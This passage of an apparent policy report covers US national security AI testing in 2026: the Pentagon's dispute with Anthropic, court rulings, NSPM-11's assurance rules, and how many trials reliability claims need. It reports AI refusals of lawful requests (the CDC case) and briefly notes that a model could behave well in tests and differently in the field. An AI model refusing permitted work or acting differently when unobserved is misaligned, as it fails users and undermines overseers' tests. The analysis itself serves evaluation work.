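The board's power to waive the tests in the Framework that accompanied NSM-25 was less clear. The Framework was not a statute, but it came from a president and was still in force in January 2026. It allowed only each agency's chief AI officer to waive its tests. A Pentagon board cannot normally override a president's instructions, and the strategy does not mention the Framework. The strategy also does not require the board to publish its waivers, so outsiders may never learn which tests the board has waived.

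The strategy requires the CDAO to track how fast the seven projects deploy software and how long each cycle of improvement takes. The CDAO must also measure the "usage and mission impact" of AI systems more broadly, and the results will be the main basis for deciding which systems to fund or retire.

Mission impact could be a good measure, because validation also involves checking whether a system serves its purpose, but much depends on what the CDAO counts. Suppose a new version of the vehicle finder cuts the time from photograph to report from 40 minutes to 10, while its recall falls from 75% to 60%. The new version would score better on a measure based on time or the number of users. The missed trucks would count against it only if somebody checked the unflagged photographs, which takes time and does not increase usage.

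### The new meaning of Responsible AI

Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", Hegseth redefined what the department expects of Responsible AI. He made a model's objectivity a buying criterion and required models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". A usage policy is a supplier's list of what customers may not do with its product. The acquisition under secretary had 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services. The CDAO must bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy but has no deadline.

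Hicks's 2021 tenets covered how the department trained troops, wrote requirements, and tested and monitored systems, whereas Hegseth's passage on Responsible AI covers what suppliers put into their models and contracts. The passage does not cover reliability or an operator's ability to switch a system off, but it does not withdraw the five ethical principles. In October 2026, GAO still described Responsible AI as the way the department puts those principles into practice. The table shows how this affects testers.

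| Test question | In the January 2026 strategy | Other rules that still raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system work reliably in its defined use? | Field experiments and measures of mission impact | The 2024 manual; for weapons, Directive 3000.09 |
| Do operators know when to rely on it? | Feedback from operators "within days" | The 2024 manual |
| Does it work equally well across regions and groups? | Not mentioned | The 2024 manual, through the principle "equitable" |
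| Can staff trace its training data and methods? | Documentation for connecting systems, but not for training data | The 2024 manual |
| Can people stop it? | Not mentioned | The 2024 manual; for weapons, Directive 3000.09 |
| Does the supplier forbid any lawful military use? | Central | None |

No test question has been formally dropped for the vehicle finder. The questions for chatbots and most agents, which the strategy prioritises for rapid fielding, are the easiest to remove because the 2024 manual does not cover these systems. The questions about operators' reliance, fairness and tracing data rest mostly on toolkits and guidebooks, which the CDAO has to revise. The fairness question is most at risk because the strategy says that diversity, equity and inclusion have "no place" in the department. A reviser could delete it as ideology, even though unequal recall is a fault in the tool.

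### Speed against trust

Hegseth accepts that fast adoption carries risks, but argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". By "imperfect alignment" he apparently means models that do not behave quite as intended. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports Michael's view that the department had historically used too little AI. The argument for speed is serious, because soldiers can die for lack of a good tool that is still in testing, and nobody reports those deaths the way testers report the harm a bad tool might do.

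Supporters of the older approach also want speed, but they expect users let down by one untested tool to be slow to adopt the next. GAO still took this view in October 2026, arguing that the department must develop AI responsibly so that troops can adopt it "quickly and confidently".

A simple calculation shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose 200 enemy vehicles pass through an area every month, and the current vehicle finder detects 150 of them. An update should detect 170, but it may have a fault that cuts the figure to 80. A month of testing would reveal the fault. Without testing, the unit would notice the fault after a month and go back to the old version.

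Using the update immediately gains 20 detections if it is sound and loses 70 if it is faulty. On average, this increases detections if the probability of a fault is below 20/90, or about 22%. Now suppose that after a failure the analysts refuse to use any version for another month, and find none of those vehicles by eye. A faulty update then loses 220 detections, and using it immediately increases detections on average only if the probability of a fault is below 20/240, or about 8%.

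The strategy's case for speed is strongest for updates that rarely go wrong and are easy for users to reverse, such as a new version of an office chatbot. It is much weaker for software that helps select targets, where a month of errors may kill people. Hegseth wants rapid iteration "where failure accelerates learning", but people can learn from a failure only if they detect it. The strategy requires measures of speed, use and impact, but not a count of faulty updates, which would help show which side is right.

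### The dispute with Anthropic, autumn 2025 to March 2026

The demand for models without usage limits soon led to a conflict with Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts that American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and that in July 2025 the CDAO awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon had also given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

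Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones. They permitted analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, while the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked the company to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

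Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI enabled surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The company maintained that giving up the limits would also contradict its values and founding purpose. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

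The conflict then escalated within two weeks:

- On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but refused to let a supplier hold a veto. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.
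- On 26 February Amodei publicly refused.
- On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase them out. Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with the company.
- On 3 March Hegseth signed a formal determination that Anthropic's products posed a supply-chain risk, and the company received notice the next day. Also on 4 March, Michael wrote to Amodei about a draft contract that "we are very close here".
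- On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all of the department's systems within 180 days.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court on 9 March. Section 3252 of Title 10 concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function into it or otherwise subvert it. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 defines the risk more broadly, and cases under it go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

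Anthropic won one early ruling and lost another. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a temporary ruling in its favour, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the supply of military AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

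In her final judgment on 27 August, Lin held that the president and Hegseth had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising the government and had denied it a fair process. She also found that the company did not meet section 3252's definition of a risk, and struck down the designation under that section. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that she also blocked the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. Lin stressed that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

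On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, read that law as covering the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news blog post, the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But Lin found that the government had punished criticism, while the majority found that it had excluded Claude because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term.

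Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate", listed beside words such as "sabotage", meant deliberate deception, and that the law did not cover a contractor who openly enforces limits on the use of its product. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed pro-executive rulings. Until a court rules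 otherwise, the designation under the 2018 law keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems, including those that contractors run for it.

### What each side fears

The Pentagon's main fear is that a tool an operation depends on will stop working because its maker disapproves. Michael cited Anthropic's power to change a model's guardrails and weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and an incident in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. According to press reports in the court record, the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael added in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that the department could phone the company in real time to ask for an exception to a limit. A commander with minutes to act could not rely on this.

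The D.C. Circuit majority took this concern seriously. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, it noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks that government users requested. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a think tank that supports the administration's position, Thayer (2026) argues that a supplier creates uncertainty merely by reserving control over lawful military uses, so even a well-meaning supplier can let a unit down.

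Anthropic replied that it could not do what Michael feared. Lin found it undisputed that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and cannot see the department's prompts. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the use of Claude in the operation the executive had asked about. The government's conduct also suggested that it was not greatly alarmed. After the designation, officials discussed using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, and the NSA began deploying it in April, according to news reports.

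Anthropic has the stronger case on the facts about deployed models, and the government largely abandoned its claim of backdoor access. The Pentagon's stronger argument is about the next version. The D.C. Circuit majority observed that the department could not use AI systems "trapped in amber", and Anthropic decides how to train each replacement. The department's own strategy favours models less than 30 days old, so it would soon breach that strategy if it kept an old version it trusted.

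### Safety control or reliability defect

The kind of restriction a developer imposes partly determines whether it makes a system safer or less dependable. The two disputed limits on Claude were contract terms that had no effect on the software, so no test would detect them and they could not make Claude fail during an operation. They were also a weak safety control. Lin found that Anthropic could not enforce them by technical means, so they depended on the Pentagon keeping its promise.

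Testers can, however, measure the refusals that a developer trains into a model. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Refusing to discuss dangerous germs may be a sensible control for the general public, but it is a defect for epidemiologists. In testers' terms, the model could meet its specification and still fail validation for the CDC. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem.

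Suppose testers give a model 1,000 lawful requests from its intended users and it refuses 30, a rate of 3%. If 25 of those refusals are among 50 requests from a team that plans defences against chemical attack, the model refuses half of that team's requests. An agency could set a maximum refusal rate for each use and repeat the test on every new version. It could also test whether the model still refuses unlawful requests, because a model that never refuses would score perfectly on the first test.

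The Pentagon could already do some of this. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the department and cloud companies test each new Claude model before approving it for operations, without Anthropic's supervision. Michael had warned of "drift", hidden biases and a "black box", but the government did not explain in the record why these tests would miss such problems. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

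Tests can miss rare faults. If a model misbehaves on one request in 10,000, a test of 1,000 random requests has about a 90% chance of missing the fault. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box". The observation is correct, but it applies equally to the models that would replace Claude, so changing suppliers does little to solve the problem of unpredictability.

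The phrase "any lawful use" creates a separate difficulty because it covers whatever the law permits, while assurance covers only the uses for which somebody has evidence. A language model may lawfully help to select targets long before tests show that it does so well. In this respect, Anthropic's statement that Claude was not ready for lethal autonomous warfare resembled the limits that a developer records on a model card. Testers would want to know Anthropic's reasons, whatever the contract allowed.

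The Pentagon can argue that permission to use a model does not commit it to fielding the model. Even under an "any lawful use" clause, Directive 3000.09 requires realistic tests of an autonomous weapon and, in most cases, approval by senior officials. If the department's own tests showed that a later model was reliable enough, a contractual ban would prevent it from acting on that evidence without the company's consent. This is a good reason for the government to make the final judgement. However, the directive's safeguards are less reassuring because the department has created a board to waive non-statutory requirements, including those in the directive, while a supplier's contractual limit would still apply after a waiver.

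The D.C. Circuit majority left it to the president and the Secretary of War to balance these risks. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, separates the question of who controls a deployed system from what that system may lawfully do. The White House answered the question of control in June 2026 by barring suppliers from disabling fielded systems. Nguyen thinks it is still unresolved whether the developer, the executive, the courts or Congress should set the limits on use, and he would give that authority to Congress.

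## The June 2026 presidential memorandum and its definition of assurance

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on 5 June 2026, three months after the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The memorandum replaced President Biden's NSM-25 and made assurance one of four headings of national security AI policy. It applies to the "national security enterprise", meaning the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and any other agency that uses national security systems or has a national security role. A Treasury office that tracks terrorist finances on a classified network would therefore have to follow it.

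### The four pillars

The White House calls the four headings pillars:

- Adoption: agencies must find missions where AI would help, remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and give their staff the most advanced models without delay.
- Adaptation: agencies should draw on commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers and fit it to the task. They may customise or build their own where security or the mission rules out a commercial product.
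- Assurance: AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, suppliers must not be able to disable it, and agencies must test it.
- Accountability: agencies may not use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance. Commanders and agency heads are responsible for this.

Adapting products also creates work for testers. Agencies have to optimise each product for its intended use and share customised products where possible, so someone has to validate a shared product again for its new use. The memorandum does not specify who. Sharing should become more common, because the memorandum gives the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, ODNI and the NSA 120 days to start exchanging data and models.

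### The assurance pillar clause by clause

The assurance pillar is three sentences long. It first requires agencies to assure that all the AI they adopt is "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and operates in accordance with law, policy and guidance.

The word "all" makes this requirement broad. Section 1533 sets an assessment deadline only for major systems, and the operational test manual leaves out generative AI, but Trump's requirement covers even a chatbot with ten users. The words "designed to be" weaken the requirement, because a supplier could produce design documents showing that it intended a model to be reliable without showing that the model is reliable.

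The pillar's last sentence partly fills this gap by calling for "rigorous security and functionality measures", including TEVV, to assure confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability. Confidentiality, integrity and availability are the traditional goals of information security. They mean that secrets stay secret, nobody tampers with the system, and it works when users need it. Interoperability means that it works with other systems. Of the four qualities in the pillar's opening sentence, only reliability is also on this list. The memorandum therefore expressly links testing to reliability, but an agency could try to establish robustness, steerability and controllability in some other way.

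NSPM-11 defines eleven terms, but does not define assurance, testing, validation or "rigorous". One of the defined terms, "AI incident response", appears nowhere else in the public text.

### The rule against disabling a system

The pillar's middle sentence addresses the fear behind the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, that a supplier might cut off a tool during an operation. It requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary is able to prevent the use of an AI system that missions depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

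The rule is about whether a company has a power at all, even if a contract forbids the company to use it, and testers can check for that. They could run the vehicle finder for a month on a network with no connection to its supplier, set the clock past the licence's expiry date, and see whether the software still works. To detect changes, they could compare a digital fingerprint of the model file with that of the approved version.

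These checks don't help when a model runs on the supplier's own computers, because the supplier can always switch the computers off. Whether the rule permits such a service depends on which verbs the approval wording applies to. In the White House text, that wording comes directly after "materially modify", so on a strict reading no company is allowed to have the capability to disable a system, even with approval. Agencies might then have to run every important model on hardware that the government controls. Nguyen takes the approval wording to cover disabling and degrading as well.

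The part about modification is the most useful to testers, since their results apply only to the version they tested. But it can also delay security fixes. If a supplier finds a security hole and the patch takes two weeks to approve, the system stays exposed during that time. The memorandum does not define a "material" change, so an agency could decide in advance which small repairs need no approval.

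The rule does not cover a model that fails its users because it already tended to refuse lawful requests when it was delivered, since that model has not changed. It is also unclear whether the rule covers contractual limits like the two that Anthropic kept.

To enforce the policy, Trump ordered agencies to terminate contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the four pillars. This includes work the companies do as subcontractors. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) describes this as an order to end contracts with AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. That description goes further than the memorandum's text, since none of the pillars requires suppliers to accept "any lawful use".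 Still, an agency head could treat a usage limit as a way to "prevent use of" a system, and a company that disagreed would have to go to court.

The same penalty could help testers if agencies applied it to suppliers that repeatedly obstruct evaluation. Agency heads may also grant exceptions of up to a year, including for "test and evaluation arrangements", so an agency could keep testing a banned company's model against its replacement.

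### The four qualities and what testers could measure

The White House definitions are one sentence each. The last two columns of the table are illustrations.

| Quality | Definition in NSPM-11 | A possible measure | What somebody still has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions" | Share of trials that succeed | What counts as a failure, and how many are acceptable |
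| Robustness | The ability to "maintain a level of performance" in varied circumstances, including unintended ones | Success rate in each set of conditions | Which conditions to test, and what level to maintain |
| Steerability | The ability "to shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues given objectives | Share of instructions the system follows, as a rough substitute | Which objectives to try, and how to examine internal behaviour |
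| Controllability | The ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct it when needed | Time to notice a fault, and time to stop or correct the system | Who monitors, and how fast they must act |

Reliability is the most familiar of these to engineers. NIST uses an almost identical definition from an international standard, but it includes the words "for a given time interval", which the memorandum's definition lacks. A program with a 1% chance of crashing in any hour has a 99% chance of getting through one hour but only about a 79% chance of getting through a day. A tester working from the memorandum alone could report either figure as the program's reliability.

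The words "as required" matter even more. The vehicle finder in the earlier example had a recall of 75%. Assuming for simplicity that its chance of spotting one truck does not depend on whether it spots the others, it would flag at least one truck in a convoy of five about 99.9% of the time, and all five about 24% of the time. The same software would therefore almost always meet a requirement to notice the convoy, but would usually fail a requirement to count its trucks.

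### How many trials reliability takes

The numbers in the following calculation are illustrative and do not come from the memorandum. An army test team puts the vehicle finder on a drone and sends it along roads where the team has hidden a convoy. A flight succeeds if the drone reports the convoy. The team wants to show that at least 95% of flights succeed.

If a drone's true success rate were exactly 95%, its chance of completing two flights in a row would be 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, and its chance of completing n flights in a row would be 0.95ⁿ. For 45 flights, that chance is just under 10%, and it is even lower for a less reliable drone. If the drone does complete 45 flights without a failure, the team can therefore claim with 90% confidence that it is at least 95% reliable.

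In general, for a reliability R and a confidence C, with no failures allowed, the number of independent trials is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), rounded up,

where ln is the natural logarithm. For 95% reliability at 90% confidence this gives 44.9, so 45 trials. For 99% reliability it gives 229.1, so 230.

| Reliability to show | At 90% confidence | At 95% confidence | At 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
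| 90% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 95% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 99% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 99.9% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

NSPM-11 sets neither the required reliability (R) nor the confidence level (C). Two agencies could therefore cite the same sentence of the memorandum and require very different amounts of testing for the same drone. One could call the drone reliable after ten flights without a failure, while the other could require 2,302 flights. Ten successes support a claim of only about 79% reliability at 90% confidence.

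A test that allows no failures can also fail good systems. A drone with a true reliability of 98% has about a 60% chance of failing at least once in 45 flights. The team can allow one failure, but then it needs 77 flights instead of 45 to support the same claim.

The formula works only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Forty-five flights over one valley on one snowy morning are closer to a single trial than to 45, because whatever hides one truck probably hides the others. Showing the software the same photograph 45 times, or asking a chatbot 45 rewordings of one question, has the same weakness. Chatbot trials are easy to run, but if the answers are summaries of intelligence reports, somebody has to read each one and judge whether it is right.

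The count of flights also has to restart when a new version might behave differently. At ten flights a day, 230 flights take 23 days. The Pentagon wants to give users each new model within 30 days, which leaves a week.

### Why robustness multiplies the trials

Reliability describes how a system performs under given conditions, and robustness describes how it performs when those conditions vary. The drone in the earlier example faced 72 combinations of season, altitude, camouflage and camera. To show 95% reliability at 90% confidence in each combination, the team needs 45 flights per combination, or 3,240 in total, which would take 324 days at ten flights a day. To show 99% reliability, it needs 16,560 flights, which would take about four and a half years.

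Spreading 45 flights across all 72 combinations would leave at least 27 of them with no flight. Suppose the drone always fails in one combination, such as winter at high altitude under netting with the older camera, and never fails in the others. With conditions drawn at random, it would still pass the 45-flight test slightly more than half the time. The pass would correctly indicate that the drone is reliable, since it succeeds in nearly 99% of cases overall, but a unit that fights in the mountains in winter could not use it as evidence of robustness.

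Testers can reduce the number of flights by simulating some of them or by flying only the 12 tests that cover every pair of conditions. Repeating each of those tests 45 times takes 540 flights.

The definition makes the task harder by including circumstances "outside intended operating conditions", which no one can list in full. Examples include smoke, a cracked lens, and a type of truck that did not exist when the developers trained the model. The task is easier in another respect, because the definition requires only "a level of performance", which can differ between conditions. If the army accepts 80% in unusual conditions, 11 flights without a failure are enough for each condition.

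### Steerability and controllability

Steerability has no comparable formula because nobody has defined what counts as a trial. A reliability test counts successes at a fixed task, but steerability means getting a system to pursue whatever objectives somebody gives it. There is no list of possible objectives from which to draw a fair sample.

Testers can measure something close to it. They could give a language model 100 instructions, such as "put troop movements before supply problems", and count how many of its summaries comply. But the definition concerns "internal behavior", and a model could comply in the test for reasons that would lead it to do something else in the field. Examining those reasons requires the interpretability research that the Action Plan proposed. The memorandum also tells agencies to prioritise research on all four qualities, subject to funding. For now, it is more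 realistic to follow NIST's *Measure*, part of the guidance for its risk framework, which advises organisations to document properly which characteristics they cannot measure.

A high score would not always be desirable, because a model that readily takes on new objectives may also be more open to prompt injection. Testers would have to check both whether the model can be steered and who can steer it.

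Controllability is easier to test. The international standards body ISO (2024) has published a controllability specification that covers observing a system's state, transferring control, the cost of the transfer, and verification and validation. The AI Standards Hub, a website about such standards, says designers have to identify the points where people can observe the system and where it can pass control to a human or another outside agent. For the drone, testers could cause faults in flight and time how long the operator takes to notice each one and take over. If the requirement is to regain control within ten seconds, each fault is a trial with a clear result, so the reliability formula applies again.

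Testers should separately measure the risks of handing control to an operator. An operator who takes control of a drone in a narrow valley may crash it, so a quick handover is not always safe. Operators who know they are being tested also watch more closely than they would in the sixth hour of a quiet patrol.

Together, this definition and the rule on suppliers mean that the government holds the power to stop a system. An agency that prevents its supplier from switching off a model still needs its own way to switch it off, and the memorandum does not specify how quickly that must work.

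### The dated orders

NSPM-11 set deadlines of 90 and 120 days, which fell on 3 September and 3 October 2026, but it is less strict about measures. The table lists the orders that matter most to testers.

| Due | What | Who must produce it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | A revised Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, with yearly reviews afterwards | Secretary of War |
| 3 September | A governance policy for AI in national security systems, with reporting requirements | Committee on National Security Systems and OMB |
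| 3 September | A classified annex on sensitive issues | Nobody named |
| 3 September | A roadmap for computing resources, which should include an AI test range | President's science adviser and OMB |
| 3 October | A joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance, with guidance on baseline security practices | Pentagon, ODNI and the NSA's director |
| 3 October | Standard TEVV methods for national security AI | Pentagon through the NSA's director, and ODNI |

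The two October documents could supply the missing numbers. The TEVV methods must cover "conformity verification" (checking that a system meets its requirements) and "sustainment" (keeping a system in working order after it enters service). The NSA and ODNI could use them to set R and C for different kinds of use, though the order does not require this. Neither document names a role for NIST or CAISI.

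The methods may never be published. The October deadline is for sending them to the science adviser and the National Cyber Director, who review them "prior to publication, where appropriate" and have no deadline for that review. Four officials review the joint strategy in a similar way.

The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because the governance policy is due a month before the test methods it would need to refer to. Once the September documents are out, agencies must update all their own policies, but they have no deadline for finishing. An agency that acts promptly may therefore rewrite its test rules before the standard methods exist and have to revise them a year later.

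Commentators disagreed about what the new weapons directive would do. Crowell & Moring thought it could radically change the American approach. *Speed Over Caution* (2026), by the staff of the online military journal Small Wars Journal, suggested that the update might relax the rules for non-lethal or lower-risk autonomy and keep a human in the loop for lethal systems. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the existing definitions because people still could not agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The memorandum requires only that the new directive respect the chain of command and agree with the four pillars, so it does not particularly support any of these views.

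### What the rescission removed

Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its "associated guidance", a phrase he did not define. That guidance must have included the Framework that accompanied NSM-25. From 5 June 2026, agencies therefore no longer had a presidential list of prohibited AI uses, a set of minimum practices for high-impact AI, or a rule against using AI to estimate civilian casualties without rigorous tests.

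The replacement policy was not due for 90 days, and NSPM-11 contains no interim rules. The Pentagon still had its test manual and the 2023 weapons directive. Civilian agencies with national security systems had less existing guidance to rely on, because OMB's M-25-21 does not cover those systems.

Later the same month, Trump handled a similar problem more carefully in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), on the cybersecurity of national security systems. He rescinded two earlier directives by name, then gave the Committee on National Security Systems 90 days to decide which of the lower policies to keep and another 90 to finish withdrawing or harmonising the rest. Under NSPM-12, a lower policy stands until the committee acts on it, whereas officials reading NSPM-11 have to guess which documents count as "associated".

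NSPM-12 also affects the AI governance policy, because it re-established the committee that has to write that policy. The committee now has a chair from the National Security Council staff and four members, who represent the Pentagon, ODNI, OMB and the NSA. Agencies must comply with the committee's directives, so an AI policy issued as a directive would bind them. But the White House also gave the committee a long list of cybersecurity tasks, many due within 30 to 90 days, when it already had a deadline for the AI policy.

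### Whether ICD 505 still stands

ICD 505, the intelligence agencies' directive on AI, relies on NSM-25 for some of its rules, and the Action Plan called for the IC Standard on AI Assurance to be based on ICD 505. If ICD 505 ceased to apply along with NSM-25, the planned standard lost its basis.

The public evidence suggests that ODNI has neither reissued nor withdrawn ICD 505. ODNI's list of directives still includes it, and a separate list kept by the Federation of American Scientists gives its original date, 17 January 2025, and no replacement. The intelligence agencies' web page *AI Ethics*, in a copy saved after the rescission, still linked to the Biden-era Framework. This evidence is weak, because ODNI has archived the website with its list and no longer updates it, and an old link does not show that the Framework is still in force. ODNI may also have changed the directive in a classified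 or unpublished document.

The best reading is that ICD 505 still stands, although some of its provisions have lost their content. The legal arguments also support this reading. ICD 505 has its own legal authority, and NSPM-11 requires agencies to update their policies, which implies that those policies continue in the meantime. Congress also requires the Director of National Intelligence to have policies on AI, and Trump is unlikely to have meant to leave the director in breach of that law without mentioning it.

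| Provision of ICD 505 | Likely position after June 2026 |
|---|---|
| A chief AI officer in each agency | Unaffected |
| Checks for shifts in performance, and periodic audits | Unaffected |
| Common registry of AI models | Unaffected |
| Power to issue IC Standards | Unaffected |
| Impact assessments | Weakened, because two of their three reference points are gone and only guidance from ODNI's civil liberties officer remains |
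| Common risk framework | Still required, but without its compulsory minimum content |
| Waivers of minimum practices | Little left to waive, unless ODNI had adopted the practices as its own |

The requirement in the first row is especially secure because a statute also requires every intelligence agency to name a chief AI officer, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3334m*.

The damage to the common risk framework affects some systems more than others. The framework is the only part of the ODNI directive that applies to free public AI, so an analyst who uses a free chatbot may now have almost no AI-specific rules from ODNI to follow, apart from any ODNI has added itself.

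ODNI can restore the old testing practices without waiting for the White House, because ICD 505 lets the intelligence community's chief AI officer add restrictions and minimum practices to the risk framework. The restored practices would have to be consistent with NSPM-11, and an official would need to be ready to argue that they are not "unnecessary barriers".

The planned IC Standard can also still go ahead, because the same officer keeps the power to issue standards. But its content would have to differ from what Trump's advisers had in view in July 2025, because it could no longer take its minimum practices from the Framework and would have to fit the four qualities and the TEVV methods due in October. ICD 505 does not apply to trials that an agency runs only to decide whether to buy a product, so a standard for those trials would still need another basis, such as the testing duties that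 Congress added in December 2025.

Before the rescission, ODNI was already developing an AI policy framework and accompanying standards, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies' AI adoption* (March 2026). The stated purpose of the framework and standards was to speed up adoption, so they would not necessarily restore the lost testing practices.

### How commentators received the memorandum

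Commentators disagreed mainly over whether NSPM-11 changed the substance of policy. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on emerging capabilities, wrote that it "shows more continuity than change" (Nguyen and Horowitz). He noted that both presidents wanted a human chain of responsibility, which experts from both parties had supported for years, and he considered updating the weapons directive common sense. The order to keep the new governance policy close to OMB's civilian rules supports his view, since those rules include minimum practices for high-impact AI.

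The privacy group EPIC saw a much larger change. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), it objected that agencies had lost a framework of concrete steps and received only a general instruction to respect rights. Horowitz is right about the aims of the two memoranda, but EPIC is right about what agencies had to do the day after the signing. On 4 June agencies were not supposed to use a high-impact system that failed its tests, but on 6 June no presidential rule prohibited it. Whether the loss lasts depends on the governance policy.

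EPIC also objected to the memorandum's reference to the privacy and civil liberties "of American citizens", because constitutional and privacy protections also cover noncitizens in the United States. The phrase cannot repeal those protections, and the memorandum applies only as far as the law allows, but the wording could mislead testers. A team that took it literally might test whether a model reveals citizens' personal data without running the same test for permanent residents.

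Small Wars Journal made a related criticism of the accountability pillar, calling its language strong but its enforcement weak because no office has to oversee the bans on censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance or report on them. The old Framework required officials to report waivers of testing practices, whereas NSPM-11 requires agency heads to report, within 30 days, each exception that lets them keep a supplier whose contract they would otherwise terminate.

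Others were more favourable. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that had supported section 1533, welcomed the updates to military AI policy and the expansion of technical talent, according to Rocco in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*. Nguyen, who gave the fullest defence, argued that the government depends on AI it did not build and cannot replicate, and that NSPM-11 is a plan for managing this dependence. He called the approach "assured intelligence", meaning that the government uses the companies' technology but builds the means to trust it. The government gets leverage from large contracts, the threat of termination and having several suppliers. It also brings testing in-house instead of relying on voluntary tests through NIST.

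This is a convincing account of why the assurance pillar puts a rule about suppliers next to a rule about testing. But Nguyen goes too far in calling the standard "precise". Its definitions distinguish four qualities clearly enough, but either 10 flights or 2,302 flights could satisfy it. He accepts that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it, which he says would have to include independent evaluation, standard methods, a test range, and the people and computing power to run them. The memorandum makes the test range subject to funding.

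Horowitz's main doubt was whether anyone would trust this White House to respect checks and balances. A system built on human accountability works only if the people who enforce it do so. He wanted Congress to watch closely how agencies use AI, and Nguyen wanted it to write the assurance mechanisms into the next defence and intelligence bills and fund independent evaluation.

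## Who does the testing: NIST, CAISI and the NSA, 2025 to 2026

In NSPM-11, President Trump assigned the NSA and ODNI to write standard test methods. The memorandum does not mention NIST or CAISI, which already tests advanced models, and is not addressed to the Commerce Secretary. Eleven months earlier, the Action Plan had named CAISI as a consultant on the intelligence agencies' assurance standard.

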